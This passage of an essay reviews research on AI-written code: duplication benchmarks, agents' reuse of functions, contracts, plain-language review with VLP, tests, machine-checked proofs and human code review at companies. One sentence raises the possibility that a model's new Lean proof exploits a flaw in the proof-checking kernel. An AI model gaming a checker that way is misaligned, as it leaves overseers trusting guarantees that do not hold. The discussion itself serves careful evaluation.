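*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build a program and then extend it several times as the requirements grew. It measured verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the runs and was on average 2.3 times as high as in 473 open-source projects. Telling the agents to write clean code lowered initial verbosity by up to a third, but verbosity then grew just as fast.

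Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from real projects in *More Code, Less Reuse*. They compared each new function in a pull request with every function already in the project, using a model that represents code as lists of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. A pull request's redundancy score is the highest similarity found, so a single near-copy gives it a high score. The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's.

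All 617 of those pull requests came from one project, crewAI. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they scored a pull request that adds no functions. If they scored it as zero, agents could have a higher average only because they add functions more often, even if they don't copy more when they do.

The same paper suggests that reviewers don't object to the duplication. Huang and colleagues used a program to classify the emotions in review comments from 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' work were less often angry or disgusted and more often neutral or joyful, though they were also more often sad. The researchers concluded that plausible-looking code had made reviewers less watchful.

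This is a weak test of whether reviewers noticed. A reviewer can object to a copy in a neutral tone, for example by writing "we already have a function for this". Reviewers may also be more polite about an agent's code than about a colleague's, or care less about it. The redundancy scores came from one project and the comments from many, and the analysis didn't check whether reviewers complained about the most redundant pull requests. A direct test would plant copies of existing functions in pull requests and count how many the reviewers point out.

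### Models from later in 2026

Newer models seem to copy less. The SlopCodeBench leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page reports duplicated lines separately from other wasteful code. The first three rows below come from an earlier version of the leaderboard and the rest from a later one. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. The last column gives the share of stages at which the program passed every test.

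| Model | Duplicated lines | Erosion | Stages solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 10.3% | 0.74 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 0.51 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 0.49 | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7% | 0.66 | 14.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 8.5% | 0.70 | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | 1.9% | 0.56 | 16.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 1.2% | 0.70 | 14.8% |

GPT-6 Astra's programs contain less than half as much duplicated code as those of earlier OpenAI models. But erosion hasn't fallen, so the functions aren't simpler. A function with many paths is slow to check, like one with many options, because a reviewer may have to check each path separately. The duplicate detector looks for code with the same structure, so it would miss functions that do the same job in different ways.

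The most direct test of reuse is *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), which gave agents 75 series of five tasks in established Python projects. Each task started a new session, but the agent's earlier code stayed in the project. For each task, a strong model had written a reference solution that calls existing functions, and the researchers checked whether the agent called the same ones. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each with two sets of tools.

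Agents called between 49% and 76% of the project's functions that the reference solution used, and between 67% and 86% of their own earlier functions. Reuse of their own functions fell from 84% in the second task to 69% in the fifth. The agents had nearly always opened the relevant code, so they weren't failing to find it. By the fifth task, 51% of the series contained at least one function that an agent had written again. Ma and colleagues counted a function as written again if the agent didn't call it but did call at least 80% of the functions it relies on.

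The reference solution is only one way to do each task, so some of the "missed" functions may have been reasonable to leave out. The rewriting measure is stricter and less open to this objection. DeepSeek's model reused the most, rewrote the least and passed the most tests, which suggests that reuse doesn't make code less correct.

In a further experiment with Qwen3.7-plus, Ma and colleagues varied what they told the agent about its earlier work. With no information, it reused 30% of its own functions. A list of each function's name, inputs, result and behaviour raised that to 68%. With the complete source code of its earlier work, the agent reused 29% and rewrote more functions than it did with no information. The list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code didn't, so the wording may account for some of the difference. With the list, the agent also explored less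 of the project, and its reuse of other people's functions fell from 59% to 51%.

These rates affect how soon a function saves a checker as much time as was spent on it. If that takes eight calls, the function needs about 12 suitable occasions when the model uses it 68% of the time, and about 27 when the model uses it 30% of the time. Five tasks are too few to show whether that many occasions arise. Even the reference solutions called each earlier function less than once on average in later tasks.

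## Checking what a function promises instead of its code

Ma and colleagues found that an agent reused far more of its earlier functions when it had a list of what each one did than when it had their complete source code. A person checking code might also do better with a statement of what each function does than with its body. This is safe only if the statement is a full contract, with both requirements and guarantees, and somebody checks the contract too.

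### Three checks on one function

Suppose an online shop wants to know how much its top buyer has spent, and a model answers with this line:

```python
answer = max(per_group_sum(buyer_ids, amounts))
```

Chuang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Improving Agent That Grows Its Own DSL*, describe a system whose language model wrote `per_group_sum` for questions like this. A simple version in ordinary Python would be

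```python
def per_group_sum(keys, values):
    totals = {}
    for key, value in zip(keys, values):
        totals[key] = totals.get(key, 0) + value
    return list(totals.values())
```

The function goes through the two lists side by side and keeps a running total for each key. If the keys are buyers A, B, A and the amounts are 10, 5, 7, it returns 17 for A and 5 for B. Its contract might require two lists of equal length, with only numbers in the second, and guarantee one total for each distinct key, but not the order of the totals.

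The contract has to match what the shop wanted. If the shop records every guest purchase under a blank buyer ID, the function treats all the guests as one buyer, who may well rank first. Reading the code more carefully wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the code does what the contract guarantees. Only someone who knows how the shop records guests, or who asks, can find it.

The code also has to meet the contract. Before and after each pass through the loop, `totals` holds the correct sum so far for every key. Programmers call a statement like this an invariant. It is true before the first pass, when there is nothing to add up, and each pass adds one value to the right total, so it is still true at the end. Checking this takes no knowledge of the shop, so it is the easiest check to automate.

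Finally, every caller has to meet the function's contract. Suppose Ana buys something for 20, Ben gets a refund of 5, Ana spends another 30 and Ben spends 40. The program removes refunds from the amounts before calling the function but leaves the matching buyer ID in place, so the amounts are 20, 30 and 40 while the buyers are still Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben. Python's `zip` stops at the end of the shorter list without warning, so the function credits Ana with 20 and 40. The program prints 60, although Ana spent 50. One extra line that stops the program when the lists differ in length would produce an error message instead of the wrong total.

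In the break-even formula, checking the code against the contract counts toward *b*, the time spent once per function, and checking the caller counts toward *c*, the time spent on every program. Deciding whether the contract is the right one counts partly toward both, because a person has to reconsider it when the question changes. For example, grouping guests together is wrong for finding the top buyer but right for comparing guests with registered customers.

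This contract is about as long as the code, so reading it instead saves little time. Contracts save more time when the function body is long. However complicated a sorting function is, its contract only has to guarantee that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input.

### Putting the code into plain language

That sorting example comes from *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes VLP, a system that lets people check programs without reading code. VLP translates a Python program into structured English and shows the user questions about lines that may not match the request.

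VLP translates most of the program into English by fixed rules, because a model's summary might leave out the detail that is wrong. It parses the Python into a tree and gives each kind of statement a set English form, such as "There is a calculate_score function, whose input is a decimal". Calls to outside libraries and some compact expressions would be unreadable in this form, so a language model writes a short phrase for those, while the rules still supply the inputs and the result.

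VLP then splits the user's prompt into separate requirements and links each one to the lines of the description that carry it out. A requirement with no linked line may be a missing step, and any leftover lines may be things the user never asked for. A language model checks these gaps and the linked pairs, and generates questions for the user about suspected mismatches. For the shop, one question might be whether purchases without a buyer ID should count as one buyer. The user can accept a suggested fix, keep the line or explain what they meant, and VLP changes the code to match.

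Once the user has approved the description, a language model checks that the program uses its libraries properly, and a tool called CrossHair searches for inputs that would break any guarantee the user approved. This search is a form of bounded model checking, which covers every possible run of a program, but only up to a set limit.

The approach can work only if mistakes are visible in the description. To test this, Yuan and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt 148 difficult programming tasks. Two experienced programmers then reviewed each bug and judged that 156 of DeepSeek's 191 (82%) and 169 of Claude's 203 (83%) were recognisable from the English alone. For most of these, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough. The rest mainly involved library details, such as what an argument means or whether a call has side effects.

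These percentages are roughly an upper limit on how often users would notice the problem. The two programmers could see the tests, the error message and the code, so they knew what had gone wrong before they looked for it in the description. A user would have to notice it unprompted or with the help of VLP's questions.

Of the bugs visible in the description, 44% to 47% arose because the prompt left something open and the model guessed, for example by dropping records that the user expected to keep. Checking the code against the prompt cannot settle these cases. The user has to say what they want, and a plain-language contract gives them something definite to respond to.

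### Eight people and four methods

Yuan and colleagues tested VLP with eight people, four programmers and four with little programming experience. Each person did eight tasks, two each with VLP, ClarifyGPT, PInG and TiCoder. ClarifyGPT users answer questions before it writes the code, PInG users edit comments on the code, and TiCoder users judge test cases. Six tasks were general programming, and the other two came from finance papers and had longer programs.

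VLP noticeably slowed people down on the short tasks. This fits the experiment with Java novices, where an extra layer of explanation took more time than it saved on very short programs. VLP did better on both finance tasks and some of the harder general ones. People got more programs right with it than with faster methods, and took less time than with methods of similar accuracy. They also rated it highest for finding problems, understanding the code and confidence in using the result.

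The evidence is thin, though. Only two people used each method on each task, so one slow reader could change the result. All eight tasks started from a program that was wrong, so the study couldn't measure how often VLP's questions would lead someone to change a program that was already right. None of the four groups simply read the Python, so the study also doesn't show whether reading a description is faster than reading code.

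On the finance tasks, VLP with GPT-5.4 produced an average of 86 questions per task, or about one for every four lines in a program of roughly 330 lines. If each question takes 15 seconds, answering them all takes about 21 minutes, while reading the program at 200 lines an hour would take more than an hour and a half. But the 15 seconds is a guess, and if each question took just over a minute, reading the code would be about as fast. Around 45% of the questions led to no change in the code.

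In the paper's main result, VLP raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from between 28.7% and 73.2% to between 65.4% and 93.5%, depending on the model and the tasks. A language model played the user in this experiment and could consult the reference solution. A person who already knew the correct program would need VLP much less. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from the links to the prompt, which direct the user to the right lines. On the harder general tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 91.9% with the links and 72.3% without them.

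### Tests as part of a contract

A test specifies the correct output for one input, which makes it a very small part of a function's contract. Someone who doesn't know Python can still confirm that if Ana spent 10 and 7 and Ben spent 5, their totals should be 17 and 5.

In TiCoder, which Fakhoury and colleagues published in 2024, a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and the user marks each test as right or wrong. TiCoder uses the answers to work out what the user meant and to improve the code. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues used a version with five programs and five tests per task.

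How much a user's answer reveals about the code depends on the test. Python's built-in tool `groupby` combines equal keys only when they are next to each other, and a model could easily use it in `per_group_sum` by mistake. With buyers A, A, B and amounts 10, 7, 5, the faulty version and the correct one both return 17 and 5. With buyers A, B, A and amounts 10, 5, 7, the faulty version returns 10, 5 and 7, while the correct one returns 17 and 5. A user who approves the first result is right, but that answer doesn't distinguish the two programs. It is therefore more useful to show users tests on which the candidates disagree, although no test will make the candidates disagree over this mistake if all five of them share it.

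Some outputs are hard for anyone to judge. Few people could tell whether a trading strategy's results for ten years of prices are correct to the third decimal place. Yuan and colleagues raise this problem for finance and data science in general, where users would have to do the calculation themselves to know what to expect. Participants in their study also rated TiCoder as more work than VLP.

People can also misjudge tests. The 86 Python programmers in the experiment on model-written assertions had a very similar task, and they correctly judged only 49% of the incorrect assertions. Yuan and colleagues' large-scale comparison had no such mistakes because its simulated user judged TiCoder's tests by running the reference solution.

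### Proofs that software checks

A proof can show that code meets its contract for every input, whereas a test covers only one. In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models are ideally suited to writing these proofs. If a model writes an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it and the model tries again, so a person never has to read the proof.

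Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks, as part of a project with the company Theorem.

Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a failure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 of these tests, that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Testing could never cover all such inputs, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million of them.

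The guarantee holds only when each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. It covers the library only as the fuzz test uses it, so it doesn't cover another program that calls a different function or calls the same one with inputs that the test never produces.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the proofs at a billion lines. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would take one person about 2,500 working years, but the kernel of the Rocq proof system checks them instead. A person still has to read the formal statement of the property, the models of the processor and of Linux, and the fuzz tests, to see which parts of each library the tests reach. Claude also patched some bugs, and someone should read those patches, because a patch that stops a crash can also change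 what the library does.

"Doesn't crash" is a weak contract. The faulty `per_group_sum` that only combines neighbouring keys never crashes, and neither does TroVE's `is_cube`, which returns the wrong answer for 8. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the unwritten rules for how the software should work, and notes that they rarely set off the failures that automated tools look for. The proofs do cover failed assertions, so if someone added a line to a fuzz test asserting that the buyers' totals add up to the total of all the amounts, the same kind of proof would cover it. That assertion still wouldn't catch the `groupby` mistake, since 10, 5 and 7 also add up to 22, but asserting that there is one total per buyer would.

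Other projects have proved much stronger contracts. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. One of them, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which define the properties and the processor's behaviour.

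At 200 lines an hour, one person could read the 26,000 lines in 130 hours, though definitions this dense probably take longer. That saves time only compared with reading the library's own code as closely, since nobody would have read the proofs anyway. But the description of the processor can be reused, like a shared function. Once people have checked it, it can support proofs about any program that runs on that kind of chip. Keles points out that when proofs are about compiled programs, as in both projects, nobody has to trust the compiler, and one model of the chip works for programs written in many languages.

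Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library written entirely by language models. Each routine comes with a proof that it computes exactly what a mathematical specification of the algorithm requires and that its running time doesn't reveal secrets. The routines are written in assembly, a language close to machine code that is notoriously hard to review. Because the library supports six types of processor, a person can read one specification of an algorithm instead of six assembly programs. Cryptography is unusually well suited to this approach because public standards already define the right answer, which they don't for something like how a shop should count its guests.

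### Letting functions into a library

A library that grows automatically needs a rule for which functions to accept. TroVE accepts a function if it appears in the program that wins the vote. Chuang and colleagues wanted a stricter rule because their system answers questions about financial records, where a total is either right or wrong, and nobody gives it the right answers. The system builds its answers in a small restricted language from functions called operators. It writes a new operator when questions keep requiring something the existing ones can't do.

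To get in, a new operator has to pass several tests:

- The model writes it twice, independently, and both versions must give the same results on the records of 63 made-up merchants and on awkward inputs such as empty lists.
- It must obey rules that link it to operators the system already trusts. For `per_group_sum`, the totals for all buyers must add up to the grand total.
- Every question it makes answerable must get the same answer from a second expression that the model writes from the question alone.

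Chuang and colleagues tested this gate by making 138 faulty versions of 14 operators, each with one small change. The gate accepted none of them when the second version was independent, and ten when the researchers put the same fault into both versions. A gate that accepted anything that runs would have accepted 129. Much of library learning is based on accepting functions because they make programs shorter, and that rule would have accepted 101.

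A language model acting as judge did nearly as well as the gate. Like the gate, it accepted none of the 138, but it wrongly rejected two of the 14 correct operators, while the gate rejected one. Chuang and colleagues rightly object that a judge's opinion gives people nothing to check, but a difference of one operator doesn't show that the gate is more accurate.

The planted faults were also easier to catch than the more worrying kind, misunderstandings shared by both versions. Two independent versions will rarely contain the same random slip, but they may well share a misunderstanding, as the N-version experiments found with human programmers. If the description is "the total for each buyer", both versions will combine all guests into one total, their outputs will match, and the code will pass the gate. The gate checks whether the code matches its description, but it cannot detect whether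 the description matches what people wanted.

Three members of the project team rated all 53 operators without knowing the gate's decisions. All three agreed that the two versions of every operator computed the same thing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the raters belonged to the team and, if all 53 pairs had already passed the gate, they had no bad pairs to catch. They rated the name and description accurate for only 81% of the operators, so about ten might mislead someone who reads the contract and skips the code. For example, one operator that counts the items in each group is named `mode_counts`, although a mode is the most common value.

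They also rated 150 of the system's questions and answers, and judged that 89% of the expressions computed what the question asked, or 84% for questions that needed a new operator. The system had accepted all these answers because two expressions agreed.

The operators were used often enough to justify some checking. In each of three runs on merchants' records, the system accepted fewer than ten operators, and between 53 and 254 kinds of question depended on them, an average of more than eight kinds per operator. The model made up the questions itself, so real users might need the operators less. On hospital records, however, the system accepted the same capability several times under names such as `sum_by`, `agg_by` and `keyed_reduce`. Each was correct, but a person would have to read several contracts to learn that they do the same job.

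### Mistakes in contracts and in the tools that check them

A contract can be true and still far too weak. If a sorting function only has to return a list in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the contract. A requirement that no input can meet is even worse, because the function then satisfies any guarantee and a kernel will accept the proof. Yuan and colleagues cite several studies in which language models struggled to write properties that were both provable and strict enough to rule out wrong behaviour.

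Breaking the code on purpose is a good way to find a weak contract. If someone changes `+ value` to `- value` in `per_group_sum` and the contract still holds, the contract is missing something. The experiment with 138 faults tested the rules about totals this way, and those rules caught 128 of the faults without a second version of the operator to compare against. This takes computer time but hardly any human time, so it makes sense to do it for every function in a shared library.

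Contracts can also be too strict. In Chuang and colleagues' system, 22 of the operators the model proposed failed only because they broke a stated rule. At least ten of these were correct, but the model had stated the rule wrongly. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tasks, the user asks for a program that deletes certain files and logs their names. The test also requires one particular logging function, which isn't in the prompt, so a program can do everything the user asked and still fail.

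The program that was proved correct may also differ from the one that runs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which the head of Claude Code had a model rewrite a software kit in the proof language Lean, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a success at finding bugs. But if the Lean version differs from the kit, a proof about one doesn't carry over to the other, and the same model wrote the Lean version, the contract and the proof. Their firm sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that specifications need expert attention, though their reasoning holds regardless. Working on the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did, avoids most of this problem, but the models of the processor and of Linux could still be wrong.

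Keles argues that people should name the properties that someone has proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified". Older showpieces of the field, such as the seL4 operating system kernel and the CompCert compiler, still had bugs after years of expert review. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, and it can't all get that much attention. Proof checkers can also have faults. When a model produces a new proof in Lean, people now discuss whether it might have exploited a flaw in Lean's proof-checking kernel, and many validate the proof with a separate tool.

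People may also not be very good at judging contracts. If they judge them no better than the 86 programmers judged assertions, the contracts they approve will be wrong only a little less often than contracts nobody has read. A proof wouldn't catch a wrong contract, because it shows only that the code satisfies the contract.

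## Human review of AI-written code in working software teams

In ordinary software teams, a colleague usually checks a model's code by reviewing a pull request, though they may approve it without reading it. Reviewers also have other changes waiting and their own code to write. Company records cover these conditions far better than experiments do, but they only log when people commented, approved or merged, so they don't show what reviewers read or missed.

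### Looking longer at code with an AI label

Reviewers may treat code differently because they think a model wrote it. To isolate the effect of this belief, Khojah and colleagues used only human-written code in their eye-tracking experiment. They took pre-October 2021 code from two open-source Python projects, cut it down to four files of about 77 lines and planted faults. They then labelled some passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, a made-up tool. Half of the 32 practitioners saw each passage with the label and half without it.

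The 60% rise in viewing time came from a 25-line passage, where the label added about 15 seconds. On six lines with nested conditions, it added about 5 seconds, a rise of a third, and on very short passages it made no real difference. If 15 seconds is a 60% rise, people spent about 25 seconds looking at the unlabelled version, or about one second per line.

Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes jumped about the same distance from point to point with and without the label. Shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading, while longer ones suggest skimming.

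Some of the extra time may have come from reading the prompt rather than from distrust. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. A label without a prompt might add less time.

Without detection scores, the evidence on whether looking longer helps reviewers find bugs is indirect. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, though better reviewers may both look longer and find more. They also cite an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers who thought a patch was machine-generated shifted their gaze from the code to the tests. Labelling code as machine-generated could therefore draw attention away from a fault as well as towards it. Tufano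 and colleagues scored detection, but they tested reviewers who had a model's help, not reviewers who believed a model had written the code.

Twelve of the 32 also said they used different criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and looked for poor style or inconsistency, while those who trusted it less looked for logical mistakes. Two reviewers could therefore spend the same extra time on a passage and catch different faults, depending on their past experience with models that may since have improved.

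### Twice as many pull requests per reviewer

The most detailed field evidence comes from a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study estimated AI's effect by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues whose use hadn't changed.

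| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

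Output per developer roughly doubled, but He and colleagues attribute only an increase by a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused. The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

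The percentages make careful review look scarcer than it was. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that received a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, which is slightly more per reviewer than before. Approvals without a comment rose from 50 to about 150, and pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers seem to have kept up roughly the same amount of detailed reviewing each, while nearly all of the extra code went through on a silent approval or an automated check. (A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a good change may need no comment.)

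The same bottleneck appears outside this one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records from Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering work. The August version covers 718 firms. The November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). Chen and Stratton found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but that firms' software output didn't rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

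Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, put a number on this kind of bottleneck. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two start out equally important, a standard formula with this elasticity is

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling *A* alone raises output by 21%, and no amount of extra AI effort can raise it by more than 26%. But if people also get through 25% more work, because each task takes them a fifth less time, output rises by 46%. The equal weights are an assumption, and human effort includes much more than review. Still, the formula shows why a modest saving in checking time could be worth more than a much faster model.

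### Waiting and reading

A pull request can stay open for three days while people spend only ten minutes on it. He et al. compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-authored ones took about 3% less time from first edit to opening, 15% more from opening to the first human review, and 20% more from that review to merging or closing.

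The 15% is all waiting time, while the 20% includes some reading as well as nights, meetings and the time the author takes to respond. AI-authored requests drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of review, which He and colleagues interpret as a sign that reviewers were more engaged. The extra comments could also reflect confusion, since a comment asking why a line is there counts the same as one pointing out a bug.

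*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds when reviewing an agent's code than when reviewing a person's. Only 6,519 of those conversations were about agents' code. The study identified agents' code by the account that opened the pull request, so code that a developer generated with a model and submitted under their own name counts as human-written. Every conversation in the data began with a comment, so changes that someone approved without commenting don't appear.

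None of these figures measures reading time. Baum and colleagues give a rate of 220 lines an hour for a small change. At that rate, reading the median pull request of 61 lines would take about 17 minutes. At the company He and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of changes with a human comment took over 73 hours from first edit to merge in 2026. Even if shared functions halved the reading time, they would directly remove only about eight minutes of that.

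The indirect effect could be much larger, because each change has to wait for the ones ahead of it. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week for reviews, and eight hours' worth arrive at random times. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a request's arrival to the end of its review is

*s* / (1 − *u*)

where *s* is the average time per review and *u* is the share of the reviewer's available time in use. With *u* at 0.8, that is five times *s*. If shared functions cut reading time by a fifth, *u* falls to 0.64, and the average falls to 2.2 times the original *s*, a drop of 56%. Real reviewers don't work like this model, since they can choose easy changes first or approve without reading. But when reviewers are close to their limit, a small saving in reading can remove a lot of waiting, at least until the team fills the gap with more pull requests.

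The company's delays did eventually shrink, but this was because it cleared much of its queue by letting changes bypass human review. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged changes took at least 66 hours, and that threshold then fell. For changes that got a human comment, the threshold stayed above its earlier level of about 63 hours.

### What a steady revert rate leaves out

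At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly even as human review decreased. If reviewers were approving much more bad code, one might expect that share to rise.

That is reasonable evidence against a sudden flood of code that visibly breaks things, but it says little about how accurate the reviewers were. A fault leads to a revert only if a reviewer lets it through, someone notices it, and the team undoes the change instead of patching it. As a share of all submitted changes, reverts caused by faults are

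*w* · *a* · *d* · *v*

where *w* is the share of changes that are wrong, *a* is the share of those that reviewers accept, *d* is the share of accepted faults that people notice in time, and *v* is the share of noticed faults that the team fixes by reverting. If 10% of changes are wrong and reviewers accept 40% of them, four in every 100 changes bring in a fault. If models improve until only 5% are wrong, but hurried reviewers accept 80% of those, the result is still four. The revert rate stays the same although the reviewers have become twice as likely to miss a fault.

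A lower *v* could also hide a problem, because a team that can get a patch from a model in minutes has less reason to revert. By April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown by an estimated factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests and 1.4 for reverts. He et al. couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than to open a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. But this test covered only fixes by the same author in the same repository, so it would miss a colleague's repair.

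AI-authored pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes. This means that people seldom label their reverts as AI-authored. It doesn't mean that colleagues undid less AI-authored code.

A team could estimate its reviewers' accuracy by having a second person review a random sample of merged changes in detail. If the second reviewer finds eight faults and the first had already caught four of them, the first probably catches about half of all faults. This estimate is optimistic because both reviewers tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones. Planting known faults, as Baum and colleagues did, avoids this bias but takes more work.

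### What reviewers say has changed

Reviewers think their work has changed. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August. In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they spent more effort checking whether a change addressed the right problem.

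This could mean that tools now catch the small mistakes and leave people free to think about design, or that people no longer have time for the details. The survey supports both readings. 78% of reviewers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had improved their speed. But 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. People who used AI for review also found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than people who didn't, probably because those with the longest queues were the first to try it.

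Some of the respondents' complaints about code changes are relevant to shared functions. Sixty per cent said that changes were too large more often than before, and 13% said less often. For repeated functionality, 27% said that it came up at least half the time. It had become more common for 39% of respondents and less common for 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The answers about repeated functionality fit the evidence of duplication in agents' pull requests and suggest that at least some reviewers notice it.

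About half of the respondents also said that authors were now more often unable to explain the changes they submitted. Reviewers used to read a careful colleague's work less closely, but one interviewee now gives every pull request the scrutiny they would give an intern's. If an author can't say why a model wrote a new function instead of calling an existing one, the reviewer has to work out the reason.

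About 9% of the people invited answered the survey, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The heavy reviewers who were interviewed were also more negative than the survey respondents on several points. For example, they complained that code authors ignored their comments more often than before, while survey respondents said this happened less often.

### One pull request, written two ways

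A shared function could help with some of these problems, and an example shows which. Suppose an online shop gives a full refund within 30 days of purchase, half within 60 days and nothing after that. Ten parts of its system need this rule, including the website, the phone app and the customer service screen. A model could write one function:

```python
def refund_due(paid, bought_on, returned_on):
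    days = (returned_on - bought_on).days
    if days <= 30:
        return paid
    if days <= 60:
        return paid // 2
    return 0
```

Each of the ten places then needs one line:

```python
refund = refund_due(order.paid, order.date, today)
```

The pull request has 17 new lines, not counting the lines that import the function. If the model instead wrote out the seven-line rule in each place, the pull request would have 70.

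At 220 lines an hour, the shared version takes a little under five minutes to review and the repeated version about 19. But few people would read the same seven lines ten times at the same speed. If a reviewer reads the first copy carefully and the other nine at 1,230 lines an hour, as Baum and colleagues' reviewers did with much moved code, the review takes five minutes. The shared function then saves almost no time, but the reviewer carefully checks a larger share of the code.

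When the same logic appears in ten copies, the reviewer skips most of it because it looks familiar. If the eighth copy has `<= 90` where it should have `<= 60`, or counts the days from delivery instead of purchase, the reviewer could easily miss it. A copy might also differ on purpose, say because the law gives online customers more time, and nothing in the code shows which differences are mistakes.

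With the shared function, the reviewer can read the rule once and properly, and the remaining risk is in the ten calls. Suppose one of them has the dates the wrong way round:

```python
refund = refund_due(order.paid, today, order.date)
```

For something bought five months ago, `days` is now about −150, which is less than 30, so the shop refunds the full price. Nothing crashes, and every customer who returns something through that part of the system gets a full refund, however late. Baum and colleagues' reviewers caught swapped arguments about half as often in a large change as in a small one. If that carried over, the shorter pull request would help a great deal. But ten calls spread over ten files may feel more like a large change than like a 17-line one.

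In both versions, if the model missed an eleventh part of the system that also gives refunds, the reviewer won't see that code in the pull request, because review tools show only the lines that changed.

Because of the same limitation, a reviewer of later edits can overlook a missed change in copied code or an unwanted change in shared code. Suppose the shop shortens its full-refund period to 14 days. With ten copies, the model has to edit all ten. If it edits only nine, the reviewer sees nine correct changes and nothing to show that the tenth is missing. With the shared function, the reviewer sees one changed line but none of the ten callers. If one of them handles faulty goods, for which the shop still promises 30 days, the edit breaks that promise, and the reviewer doesn't open the file where it happens.

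### Reviewing a shared function differently

The example and the earlier experiments suggest several tactics a team could try, but all of them are inferences.

The most obvious approach is to review the shared function before its callers, and more carefully. A mistake in `refund_due` affects ten places, so the function deserves more attention per line than anything else in the pull request. The author could submit the function and its tests as a separate pull request, but the callers would then have to wait for a second review, which may take days. Putting the function at the top of a single pull request avoids that wait. It also helps because reviewers tend to miss bugs in files further down the list.

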